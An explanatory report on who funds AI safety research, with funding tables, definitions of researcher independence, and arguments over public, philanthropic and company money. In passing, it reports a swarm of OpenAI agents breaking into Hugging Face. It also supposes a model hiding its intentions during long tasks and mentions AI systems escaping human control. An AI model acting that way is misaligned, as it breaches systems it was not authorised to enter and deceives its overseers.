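# Public funding and the independence of AI safety research

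## Who pays for AI safety research, and what independence means

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Much of the work is technical, such as training models to follow human intentions (alignment), trying to understand their internal workings (interpretability) and measuring what they can do before release (evaluation). Other researchers work on law, policy and forecasting. Frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) employ their own safety teams. Researchers also work outside the labs, at universities, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. An outside organisation that tests the labs' models or reviews their safety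 claims is called an evaluator.

AI safety research has three kinds of funding. Public funding is tax money from governments and their agencies. Philanthropic funding comes from foundations and individual donors. Company funding comes from firms that build or sell AI, and includes both spending on their own staff and grants to outsiders. Funders can also give in-kind support, such as computing credits or access to a model, which is important because experiments on large models need hardware that few universities own. The categories can overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are philanthropic because it is a nonprofit, but its wealth is a large stake in a frontier lab.

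One funder's spending can change how much another spends. If a foundation stops supporting a university group because a government grant now covers the group's costs, the government has crowded the foundation out. Crowding in is the opposite, when one funder's spending causes another to spend more. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to the field, tried to crowd in other funders in July 2026. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), he offered $10 million to a new grant round, Lightcone Commons, on condition that other funders also put in $10 million. Governments hope for the same effect on a larger scale. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) estimates that each pound of public research money draws in £2 of private research spending on average. That average covers public research of every kind and may not hold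 for AI safety, a small field with few commercial customers.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

Manifund, a grant platform and one of the smaller funders, keeps the fullest current account of philanthropic funding and last updated it on 1 November 2026. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Governments publish no equivalent, and their figures are in separate budget papers.

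In Britain, DSIT allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a level meant to maintain current operations. A further £120 million followed in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a much smaller budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a briefing by two officials of CAISI's parent agency, lists its current funding as $11.0 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 as $28.0 million. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.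 The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet say what the centre needs. Two other American agencies, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research arm DARPA, fund university research on interpretability and control through NSF's *AI Forge* programme.

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest models under the EU's AI Act, put about €9 million of technical safety work out to tender in 2025.

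The philanthropic and company figures in the table are Manifund's, and many of them are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Kind | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic | $409m | $1bn | 2025: published grants of two funds. 2026: planned spending on all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | Philanthropic | $0 | $250m | Estimate; no list of grants published by 1 November |
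| Longview Philanthropy | Philanthropic | $60m | $200m | Mostly other donors' money, given on its advice; 2026 is a target from a deleted page |
| Macroscopic | Philanthropic | $30m | $100m | 2026 is a ceiling, and includes animal welfare and democracy |
| Astralis Foundation | Philanthropic | no figure | $100m | Target for money raised, from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Philanthropic | $35m | $64m | Mostly AI, with some other causes |
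| Lightcone Commons | Philanthropic | $0 | $45m | Expected size of the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropic | about $15m | $40m | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropic | $10m | $20m | 2026 is an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Philanthropic | $0 | $11m | Projected from ten months; includes biosecurity |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Philanthropic | no figure | about $10m | Yearly share of €50m over three to seven years |
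| Manifund | Philanthropic | $6m | $8m | 2026 projected from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | Philanthropic | $1.2m | $4m | Includes its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public | £66m | £60m | Financial years from April; excludes the extra £120m |
| US CAISI | Public | no figure | $10m–11m | Fiscal 2026 |
| US AI Forge | Public | no figure | about $1.5m per award | One-year university awards; no total |
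| Canada's safety institute | Public | about C$10m | about C$10m | Yearly share of C$50m |
| EU AI Office tender | Public | about €9m | none added | Contracts run over several years |
| NVIDIA | Company, in kind | none | $250m | Computing for UK research, spread over five years |
| Mercor AI Safety Fund | Company | none | $5m | Commitment, with no end date |
| Frontier labs' own teams | Company | unknown | unknown | No lab's spending is on public record |

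The philanthropic rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though the 2026 sum is largely forecast. More than half of it is Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public database listed only about $287 million of 2026 grants from the two funds behind the 2025 figure. The database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation named Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and a $10 million grant. Including these brings the total to a little over half of the $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is even less certain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, a programme that also covers biological defence, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

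The 2025 sum is more reliable but somewhat too high for AI safety alone. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for that year across technical safety, security and field-building, compared with $409 million in the table. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86 per cent of the 2025 money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose sole funder until 2026 was Tallinn, went to AI. These two corrections alone reduce the 2025 total to roughly $500 million.

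Counting the same money twice causes a smaller error. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, passed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants on Manifund's platform. Manifund thinks double counting should not change the overall picture much, which seems right given the sums involved.

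British, American, Canadian and European public funding for AI safety research in 2025 and early 2026 comes to little more than $100 million a year, about a fifth of the philanthropic total. The comparison is rough, because government institutes spend much of their budgets on their own staff and testing, while foundations mostly give money away. It also leaves out university salaries and general research grants, some of which pay for safety work under another name. Counting every public programme with "AI" in its title would overstate safety funding by much more than these omissions understate it. UKRI, Britain's main research funding body, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, but that covers everything from edge computing to healthcare. Some public programmes also include private money. The British institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund, in which several payers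 combine money and a separate body chooses the grants, and its backers include frontier labs.

In-kind support is harder to compare with cash. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, gets £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The companies' contribution is larger on paper, but they set the price of their own credits, which presumably cost them less than face value to provide. NVIDIA likewise did its own valuation of the computing it pledged to British safety and security research.

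Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants that it launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* gave the total at launch as $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants. By 1 November the total was $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. This increase of a quarter in about three months probably reflects the discovery of old grants as much as new giving. According to the notes to Manifund's *Trace* (2026), AI does most of the sorting by cause and may get it wrong, and totals for funders who do not report are best guesses. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, itemised grants make up only 9 per cent of the $47 million recorded. Trace is therefore better for looking up who funded a given organisation than for making claims about the whole field.

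Funding for AI safety has grown by any count. Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on it in 2022 and was probably the largest funder in the world. A rough tally for 2023 put spending from outside the main philanthropic funds at about $45 million, made up of $32 million for safety staff at companies, $11 million for universities, and the remainder from individual donors. About $10 million of the university money came from a single government programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Coefficient Giving alone now spends several times the $73 million and $45 million combined.

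Almost all of these figures cover money from North America and Europe. China also has a sizeable field, but little information about its funding is public. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported that the consultancy Concordia AI had counted 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. There is no published figure for how much money reaches Chinese safety researchers outside established institutions. Nick Corvino, who writes on the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described them as having "basically no money".

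### What frontier labs spend on their own safety work

The largest gap in the table is in its last row. No frontier lab's yearly spending on safety research is on public record, and indirect methods of estimating it count different things.

One method estimates spending from headcount. The 2023 figure of $32 million came from guessing the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, multiplying by a typical salary, and doubling the result to cover offices, benefits and equipment. The guesses ran from 5 to 20 people at DeepMind and from 10 to 40 at Anthropic, so the total could have been from $19 million to $54 million. The method also understates computing, which can cost a lab more than the researcher who uses it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, took a similar approach to the companies of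 March 2026 and concluded that the people working on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". If that means 300 people, and each costs the $600,000 a year that the older estimate assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs together spend about $180 million before computing. Pay has probably risen since the older estimate, so this is only a rough lower bound.

Another method is to count papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) checked whether each company's published output fits its reputation in the field, where people commonly rank Anthropic first and the Chinese labs last. A commenter raised the apparently decisive objection that labs publish safety work freely but keep private most of their work on making models more capable, so the proportion between the two cannot be worked out from published papers. A lab that published only safety papers would score 100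 per cent whatever it did in private.

Better accounts would not fully settle how much labs spend on safety, because it is unclear which work counts. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, reduces harm and also makes the product easier to sell. A lab's reported safety spending could change several-fold depending on whether it counts that work as safety or as product development.

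Companies' grants to outsiders are easier to see and much smaller. The best known is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with Tallinn and several foundations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the fund's size as over $10 million. The fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

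### What independence means

A researcher is independent of a payer to the extent that the payer cannot control the choice of question, the method, access to what the work requires, publication, or the researcher's livelihood. A payer may control some of these but not others, so calling a researcher simply "independent" or "not independent" usually leaves out important information. Independence is also always relative to a particular payer. A university group that lives on government grants may be independent of the labs but quite dependent on a ministry.

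Funders can influence which questions researchers study without giving orders. For example, a doctoral student might want to study whether chatbots flatter people into bad decisions, but find that the only open call that year is for interpretability. If she wins that grant and spends three years on interpretability, nobody has interfered with her, and the question about flattery goes unstudied. This kind of steering is easy when funders pick the work themselves. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work.

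Control over method is easier to see, at least for specialists. Suppose a company hires an evaluator to find out whether its new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The contract allows two weeks of ordinary prompting but no retraining to stop the model from refusing. The evaluator truthfully reports low risk under those conditions, but someone who stole the model could take longer and retrain it.

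The main difference between AI and fields whose materials anyone can buy is access. For example, a professor might suspect that a model hides its intentions during long tasks, and need to see its internal computations to check. If the company offers her only the paid interface that every customer gets, she cannot do the study, even with tenure and a public grant. Cost is a similar barrier. Roll Call reported that Obernolte, arguing in June 2026 for a shared national computing resource, worried that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". In-kind support from a lab solves this problem, but the lab can decline to renew it.

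A company's contract with an evaluator might give the company ninety days to review any report and remove confidential material. If the evaluator found a serious flaw in March, the model could go on sale in April and the report could appear in June without the section on the flaw. Funders can also require publication. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI for science and safety, requires its grantees to open-source everything it pays for. That also limits researchers' freedom, and someone who found a dangerous technique might have good reason to resist the requirement.

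The other four kinds of independence depend on livelihood. A researcher whose visa depends on a one-year grant may soften her criticism of a company whose founder is close to her funder, without anyone asking her to. Short grants from a few sources make this kind of caution more likely, and the sources can change quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main supporter of individual researchers, made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024. Only 20 grants appear in the public record for 2025, and the fund closed in 2026. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant it had announced days earlier because of the recipient's public statements. Other grantees will have noticed, whatever the merits of the decision.

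Even when a researcher is free in all five respects, outsiders need a reason to believe it. If a lab's own scientist tests a model with complete freedom and correctly finds it safe, a legislator cannot tell that result from one the employer shaped, and sensibly discounts it. Some organisations therefore arrange their funding so that outsiders can inspect it. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies, their employees or governments, and has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* links the nonprofit's diverse funding base to its independence and research integrity.

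Having several funders protects a researcher only if those funders are separate, and in AI safety they often are not. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he and Tallinn funded the first round of Lightcone Commons. A nonprofit with grants from all three could still depend heavily on one household.

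## Four views on who should pay

People who agree that the field needs independence still disagree about who should pay for it, partly because it depends on a few rich households. Some want governments to pay most of the cost. Others trust foundations to act sooner. A third group welcomes the companies' money as long as someone else decides where it goes, and a fourth sees the state as a funder with interests of its own. Few people hold only one of these views, and the British institute's Alignment Project already combines public, philanthropic and company money. The disagreement is mostly about which funder the field should be able to rely on if the others withdrew or wanted something in return.

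### Public money as the base

The case for public funding starts from distrust of company funding, and its best-known advocates came to it by studying other industries. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies once did. They argued that in both cases the money improves the company's public image and gives it a say in what academics study. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues make the case at greater length in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). Their evidence is mostly about social media, though they are also concerned about AI. Their argument starts from the fact that the technology companies governments might regulate also generate and control the data that would show whether regulation is necessary.

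Their argument does not require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose ten researchers study whether chatbots make people lonelier. Four run experiments that last a few weeks, which seldom detect slow harms, and six follow users for years. A company that funds only the four never has to ask for a particular result. Those four publish more, get better jobs and eventually referee other people's papers, and after a decade the field treats short experiments as the normal method. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. Codes of conduct do little to prevent it, since every researcher involved may be sincere.

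On this view, research should be funded by a body that loses nothing when a finding is unwelcome. If a study shows that a model helps novices build weapons, the company may have to delay a product, and a donor whose wealth is in the company's shares loses money. A ministry sells no models, and the finding may help it do its job. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore want governments to "prioritize funding this sort of research where possible", and give two figures to show the need. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while American federal grants for the study of misinformation and disinformation came to $267 million over four years. The comparison is loose because Meta's figure covers everything it develops, but their point is that even a small percentage of it would make a large research budget.

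Some AI safety researchers share the suspicion. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee, a policy manager at a nonprofit, said that labs have "business incentives" to make their models look robust, and that people believe the labs because they employ the best scientists. The manager funds student fellowships at universities, which have ethics boards and a better claim to neutrality.

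Researchers who distrust company funding do not always look to government for the money, however. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international monitor for AI systems that escape human control. It calls sustained non-industry funding the most valuable structural change available, and suggests that philanthropy could pay for the monitor now. Bak-Coleman and colleagues paid for their own work with grants from two foundations. The argument for preferring public funding to philanthropy is that much AI philanthropy comes from AI wealth, so independent scrutiny is becoming, in the words of the technology news site TNW, "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Tax revenue depends far less on any one company.

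Public money deserves this role only if company money changes what the field as a whole asks or finds, and if governments have less at stake in the answers than companies do. Public grants must add to total funding instead of replacing other money, last long enough for people to build careers on them, and arrive in time. The Federation of American Scientists wants more federal research on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are safe and reliable), but warns that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal efforts permanently behind. Researchers also need access to the models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want legislation to secure that access, modeled on the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to share data with researchers.

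### Philanthropy as the faster payer

Philanthropists can reply that they funded the field first. Coefficient Giving began to fund AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 for a summer programme that some students around Stanford were running as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes about 100 at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety, some of them in government institutes.

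Berger made the general argument in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026), an interview for the news site Semafor. He called work on guardrails for AI "a really natural role for philanthropy", because government will not move as fast and companies should not regulate themselves. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. When Smith asked whether organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropic money, Berger said that Redwood clearly would not. He added that governments now have safety institutes, but these have had trouble keeping staff, and that the experts whom foundations support today could work for regulators later. Taken literally,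 this is a case for philanthropy to pay first, until governments are ready.

Some foundations are quick. According to Manifund, BlueDot Impact decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German technology investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, asks for a proposal of one to three pages and aims to respond within 21 days. Coefficient Giving changed its approval process for one large call for proposals, and its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Others are slower. Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners by 1 November 2026 from two calls it meant to decide in the summer. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was late to see how much more useful technical work had become, and that it was glad a smaller fund had already been paying for some.

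Berger also told Smith that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical case but no majority support and no obvious market. AI safety looked like such a cause ten years ago, when people found it weird. Donors who don't need votes can still be political, though, as Coefficient Giving acknowledges about policy work. A conservative group benefits from visibly conservative donors, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones. Some useful conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, so Coefficient Giving is trying to recruit more donors. Many grantees want only a minority of their income from any single source, so each dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more.

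People who hold this view also think philanthropists are freer than companies to support dissent. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a small grantmaker, argues that labs have incentives to prefer safety work that helps them financially, and that they neglect subjects such as alignment theory and the close study of small models. It adds that labs fund established researchers more readily than newcomers, and that outside researchers may find it easier to point out that a lab is acting irresponsibly. GTR's managing director, Lisa Beckers, wants "more independent capital" for the field, and Astralis's limits on its donors fit the same view.

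Not every foundation counts as independent for this purpose. The essay *We need unhobbled donors* gives the example of METR, a nonprofit evaluator that cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation but can take it from individual donors without damaging its standing. The OpenAI Foundation lists independent testing among the things it wants to support.

This view depends on philanthropy being faster at funding the work that matters most, which its record with small grants does not prove. The funding must also continue if AI companies lose value, and donors must be willing to fund findings that would make them poorer. Because donors are unelected, they must also choose well with little outside correction. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, invites other donors to correct its blind spots.

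### Company money that someone else hands out

OpenAI announced a grant to the Alignment Project on 19 February 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026). The grant was worth about £5.6 million, a fifth of a fund of just over £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* is the fullest statement by a frontier lab of why a company should pay for work it does not control.

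OpenAI's first reason is a division of labour. Labs are the natural place for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but they have no advantage in many other kinds of research. The Alignment Project supports work in fields such as computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, much of which a mathematician can do as well at a university as at OpenAI. It usually gives each project £50,000 to £1 million, and some projects also get computing and expert help.

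OpenAI also presents outside research as insurance. Today's main alignment methods may stop working as models become more capable, or a breakthrough may change the problem. If nearly all safety researchers worked on similar plans inside a few labs, they would probably all be wrong at the same time. OpenAI therefore wants "uncorrelated" work elsewhere, including theory that would still be useful if its own approach failed. This is a good reason for a company to pay even if it cares only about its own products.

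OpenAI says its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The AI Security Institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, and the grant let it fund more of them. A company that contributes after the review has little chance to favour a friendly applicant. It can still choose which fund to support, though, and a fund that specialised in research embarrassing to the labs might struggle to get a similar grant.

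The labs had tried a version of this before with the AI Safety Fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up to enable "independent, standardized evaluations" of frontier AI (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund, but it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). The separation between payer and grantmaker had depended on that one small organisation staying open.

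Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a more ambitious design. Companies would pay into a pooled fund that would select and pay the assessors, so that no assessor worked for the company it was judging. The plan cites as a warning Enron, the American energy company whose auditor earned large fees from it and approved misleading accounts. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool their money.

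A further argument, missing from OpenAI's announcement, is that people who profit from a risky product are arguably responsible for paying to have it checked, just as drug companies pay fees towards the American regulator's review of their medicines. On that reasoning, a compulsory levy would be better than a grant, because a company could not stop paying after a bad result.

Some critics of industry still want companies involved. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an absolute firewall between industry and academia because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and can bring their findings into real products. But this argument does not apply to every company grant. For example, Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, chooses the topics for its AI Safety Fund and excludes startups that sell AI training data, its own line of business.

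This view supports company money only to the extent that an independent panel keeps companies from influencing the grants. The panel must not soften its choices in the hope of another contribution, and companies must keep paying after unwelcome findings. Their outside grants must also add to what they would have spent on safety anyway. The view assumes that payers gain influence mainly by choosing the grants. If companies have more influence through their control over access to models, the panel protects researchers only from the smaller danger.

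### The state as an interested payer

Economists commonly argue that private payers spend too little on research because it benefits people who have not paid for it, so the state must make up the difference. Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, argued in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) that history contradicts this. Britain led the industrial revolution while its government spent little on science, and France, whose government spent more, lagged behind. The United States became the world's richest country before the federal government funded research on a large scale.

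Kealey's explanation is that copying other people's research is expensive. A chemical company cannot use a rival's discovery unless it employs chemists who understand it, and good chemists want to do research of their own. The company therefore has a reason to pay for science even though others get some of the benefit. When the state starts to pay, companies and donors cut back, and he claimed that they cut back by more than the state adds, so a public grant would leave science with less money in total.

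Kealey was writing about science in general, and his argument fits AI safety imperfectly. Much safety research leads to no product, and donors supply most of the money for researchers outside the labs. If his strongest claim did hold here, the £60 million a year that Britain has promised its AI Security Institute would drive away more than £60 million a year from other funders.

Other critics worry about control. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published in September 2026, the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American advocacy group that campaigns against what it calls a censorship industry, argues that people and institutions that once tried to govern speech on social media are moving into AI safety, where they use "government ties" to become overseers of the technology. METR, for example, collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the American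 federal government. The National Endowment for Democracy, which receives money from Congress, has developed strategies for influencing AI rules. The group fears that whoever defines "safe" AI will gain power over what AI systems say and who may use them.

Some of these links are weak. Working with RAND is different from depending on federal money, and the group's most detailed example is a former think-tank fellow who advised a programme that OpenAI paid for. The group also objects that investors in the labs support the organisations that assess the labs, so its complaint gives little reason to prefer private funding.

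A more general worry is that a government that funds research may have its own preferences about which questions researchers study. It may want its country's AI industry to grow, it may buy AI for its armed forces, or it may simply dislike a line of research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who want more public funding, complain that the American government has been playing down or ending research programmes on social media and misinformation.

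Milder versions of this doubt are common among organisations that do not object to government itself. The European think tank CFG explains in *Our funding* that it accepts grants from research agencies and public institutions but will not take its primary funding from governments or corporations. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* describes governments as vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to regulate it. If that happened, public grants could serve the companies' interests without any company paying for them.

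Kealey's case and the complaint about control depend on different facts. Kealey is right only if public money displaces at least as much private money as it adds, and private funders would return if the state withdrew. The critics of government ties are right only if officials steer research towards findings that suit them, or researchers do so unprompted to keep their grants. Either argument could be right without the other. Both sides must also show that the alternative to state funding would be better.

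### The questions in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as whether unelected donors should decide which risks get attention. Much of the rest turns on five questions of fact:

- Does public money displace private money, or attract more of it? Kealey's case depends on the answer, and so does the hope that public grants will enlarge the field. Companies and foundations may react differently.
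- What does scarcity do? When public money is short, researchers might turn to companies or foundations, change their subject, or leave research altogether.
- Does the payer shape the results? A payer could influence the findings of individual studies, or only which studies and researchers get support.
- Are philanthropists and governments independent? Donors may own shares in the labs, and governments may want their own AI companies to succeed.
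- Do protective rules work? Pooled funds, outside administrators, disclosure and limits on any one funder's share are all supposed to let researchers take money without taking direction.

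## Why public money might displace private money or attract it, and how economists test this

Kealey's argument depends on what donors and companies do when the state starts to pay. Economists have found reasons for them to spend less and reasons to spend more. Several can apply at once, so theory alone cannot show whether a public grant raises or lowers total funding.

### Donors who care only about the total

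The most exact argument for displacement is a theorem that the economist Peter Warr published in 1983 and that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). It concerns goods that benefit people whether or not they have paid, such as a method that would stop AI models from deceiving their users. The theorem assumes that donors care how much money they have left for themselves and how much research is done in total, but not who pays for it.

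Suppose two donors have $30 million each and are the only people funding a field. Each counts the other's gift as part of their own resources and wants the field to receive half of those resources. If one gives $10 million, the other has resources of $40 million, wants the field to have $20 million, and so gives $10 million. Both therefore give $10 million, the field gets $20 million, and each donor keeps $20 million.

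The state now taxes each donor $4 million and spends the resulting $8 million on the same research. Each donor has $26 million left and cuts their gift from $10 million to $6 million. The field still gets $20 million, each donor still keeps $20 million, and neither has any reason to change their gift again. The state's $8 million has displaced $8 million of gifts.

If G is the field's total in millions of dollars, each donor's rule is 2G = own money + the other's gift. Adding the two rules gives 4G = 60 + G, so G is 20 and depends only on the donors' combined $60 million. The tax moves part of that money to the state, which spends it on the field as the donors would have, so G does not change. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the later literature, that the result also holds for donors with different tastes, provided that each still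 wants to give something after the tax.

Displacement is incomplete if the tax is large enough. If the state takes $12 million from each donor and spends the $24 million on the field, the donors stop giving but cannot withdraw public money, so the field ends up with $24 million. Displacement is also incomplete if the tax falls on people who were not giving. If other taxpayers supply the original $8 million, each donor still has $30 million and gives about $7.3 million. The field then gets about $22.7 million, so the grant displaces private giving equal to two-thirds of its value. AI safety is closer to this case, because few of the taxpayers who fund Britain's AI Security Institute have ever given to the field. Kealey's claim of more than full displacement would need some other mechanism.

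Donors probably care who pays. Andreoni's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (2019) points out that people also give for the "warm glow" of giving, or for image and pride, and that charities would otherwise have little use for fundraisers. A donor who founded a fellowship and meets the fellows every year gets something from it that paying tax does not provide. If the state starts to fund similar fellowships, this donor cuts back by less than the state adds. Andreoni's laboratory study, *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, found that a tax spent on a shared good displaced only part of what people gave voluntarily, and that people who paid the tax cooperated more. The stakes in a laboratory are tiny compared with a foundation's budget, so the experiment is better evidence about motives than about amounts. Warm glow weakens displacement,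 but it gives nobody a reason to donate more because the state has donated.

Sometimes the recipient causes the displacement. Many charities set a fundraising goal for the year and roughly stop when they reach it, so a public grant early in the year means fewer appeals later. Andreoni and Abigail Payne attributed about 70 per cent of the displacement among more than 8,000 American charities to reduced fundraising. Researchers may behave in the same way. Applying for money takes weeks, and a professor who has just won a large government grant may not respond to a foundation's call for proposals, even though the foundation would probably still fund research on the subject if someone applied.

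### Higher pay instead of more research

Public money can displace research even if no private funder cuts its budget. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending goes to salaries and that the number of scientists changes little when pay rises. Much of any increase in government spending therefore goes to higher wages for people who would have done research anyway.

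Suppose that only 100 people can do a certain kind of safety research, and that each costs $200,000 a year. Foundations employ 60 of them for $12 million, and companies employ 40 for $8 million. The state then adds $5 million. If nobody new can learn the work that year, the three funders compete for the same 100 people, and the cost of each rises to $250,000. The foundations' $12 million now pays for 48 people, the companies' $8 million for 32 and the state's $5 million for 20. Total funding has risen by 25 per cent, but the number of researchers has not changed. The foundations spend as much as before but support 12 fewer people, so a study that counted only dollars would miss this displacement.

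Goolsbee found in American survey data that government research spending significantly raised the wages of scientific workers, most of all in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Firms that receive no federal money also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research.

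Public funding seems likely to bid up researchers' pay in AI safety because the field is small, its training programmes have limited places, and frontier labs want the same people. Over several years, higher pay should attract researchers from other parts of machine learning, so the effect is probably strongest when budgets jump suddenly. A foundation that triples its spending in a year also bids up pay, and philanthropic budgets for AI safety have recently grown much faster than public ones.

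### How a public grant can attract other money

A public grant can attract private money by showing other funders that a researcher is good. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, has expert panels review proposals, which most donors cannot afford to do. Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2009), in *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, argue that outside funders may therefore treat a federal grant as evidence of quality. OpenAI's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project was an unusually direct case, since the company funded proposals that government reviewers had already assessed.

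If a grant works as a signal to other funders, it should help most where they know least. Blume-Kohout and colleagues found that federal money attracted more outside money at universities that grant no doctorates and at those with lower rankings. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, found a larger effect for younger charities. Neither pattern proves that the grant works as a signal. A small university may also gain more because the grant pays for its first serious laboratory, and Blume-Kohout and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two explanations. Even if the grant is a signal, it may only redirect money. If a foundation gives $1 million to a university that has just won a federal grant, and would otherwise have given it to another university, the field's total funding does not increase.

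Public money can also attract private money by helping to pay for equipment and staff. Suppose that a computing cluster for safety research costs $10 million and is useless until someone has paid for all of it. Three foundations would each give up to $3 million, but that leaves them $1 million short, so none of them gives anything. A government grant of $4 million makes the cluster possible, and the foundations supply the other $6 million. Andreoni describes the same problem in charities' campaigns for new buildings, where the rule of thumb is to raise about 30 per cent from a few large donors before announcing the campaign. But a government grant of $10 million would have paid for the whole cluster and attracted no private money.

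Public research can also produce findings that others pay to develop. The usual argument, set out in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016), is that governments can support risky, long-term work and other funders invest once it has produced something. A university group might use a public grant to discover how to detect lying from a model's internal computations, and a frontier lab might then pay to turn the method into a monitoring tool. Findings that only show a product to be dangerous have no obvious funder of this kind.

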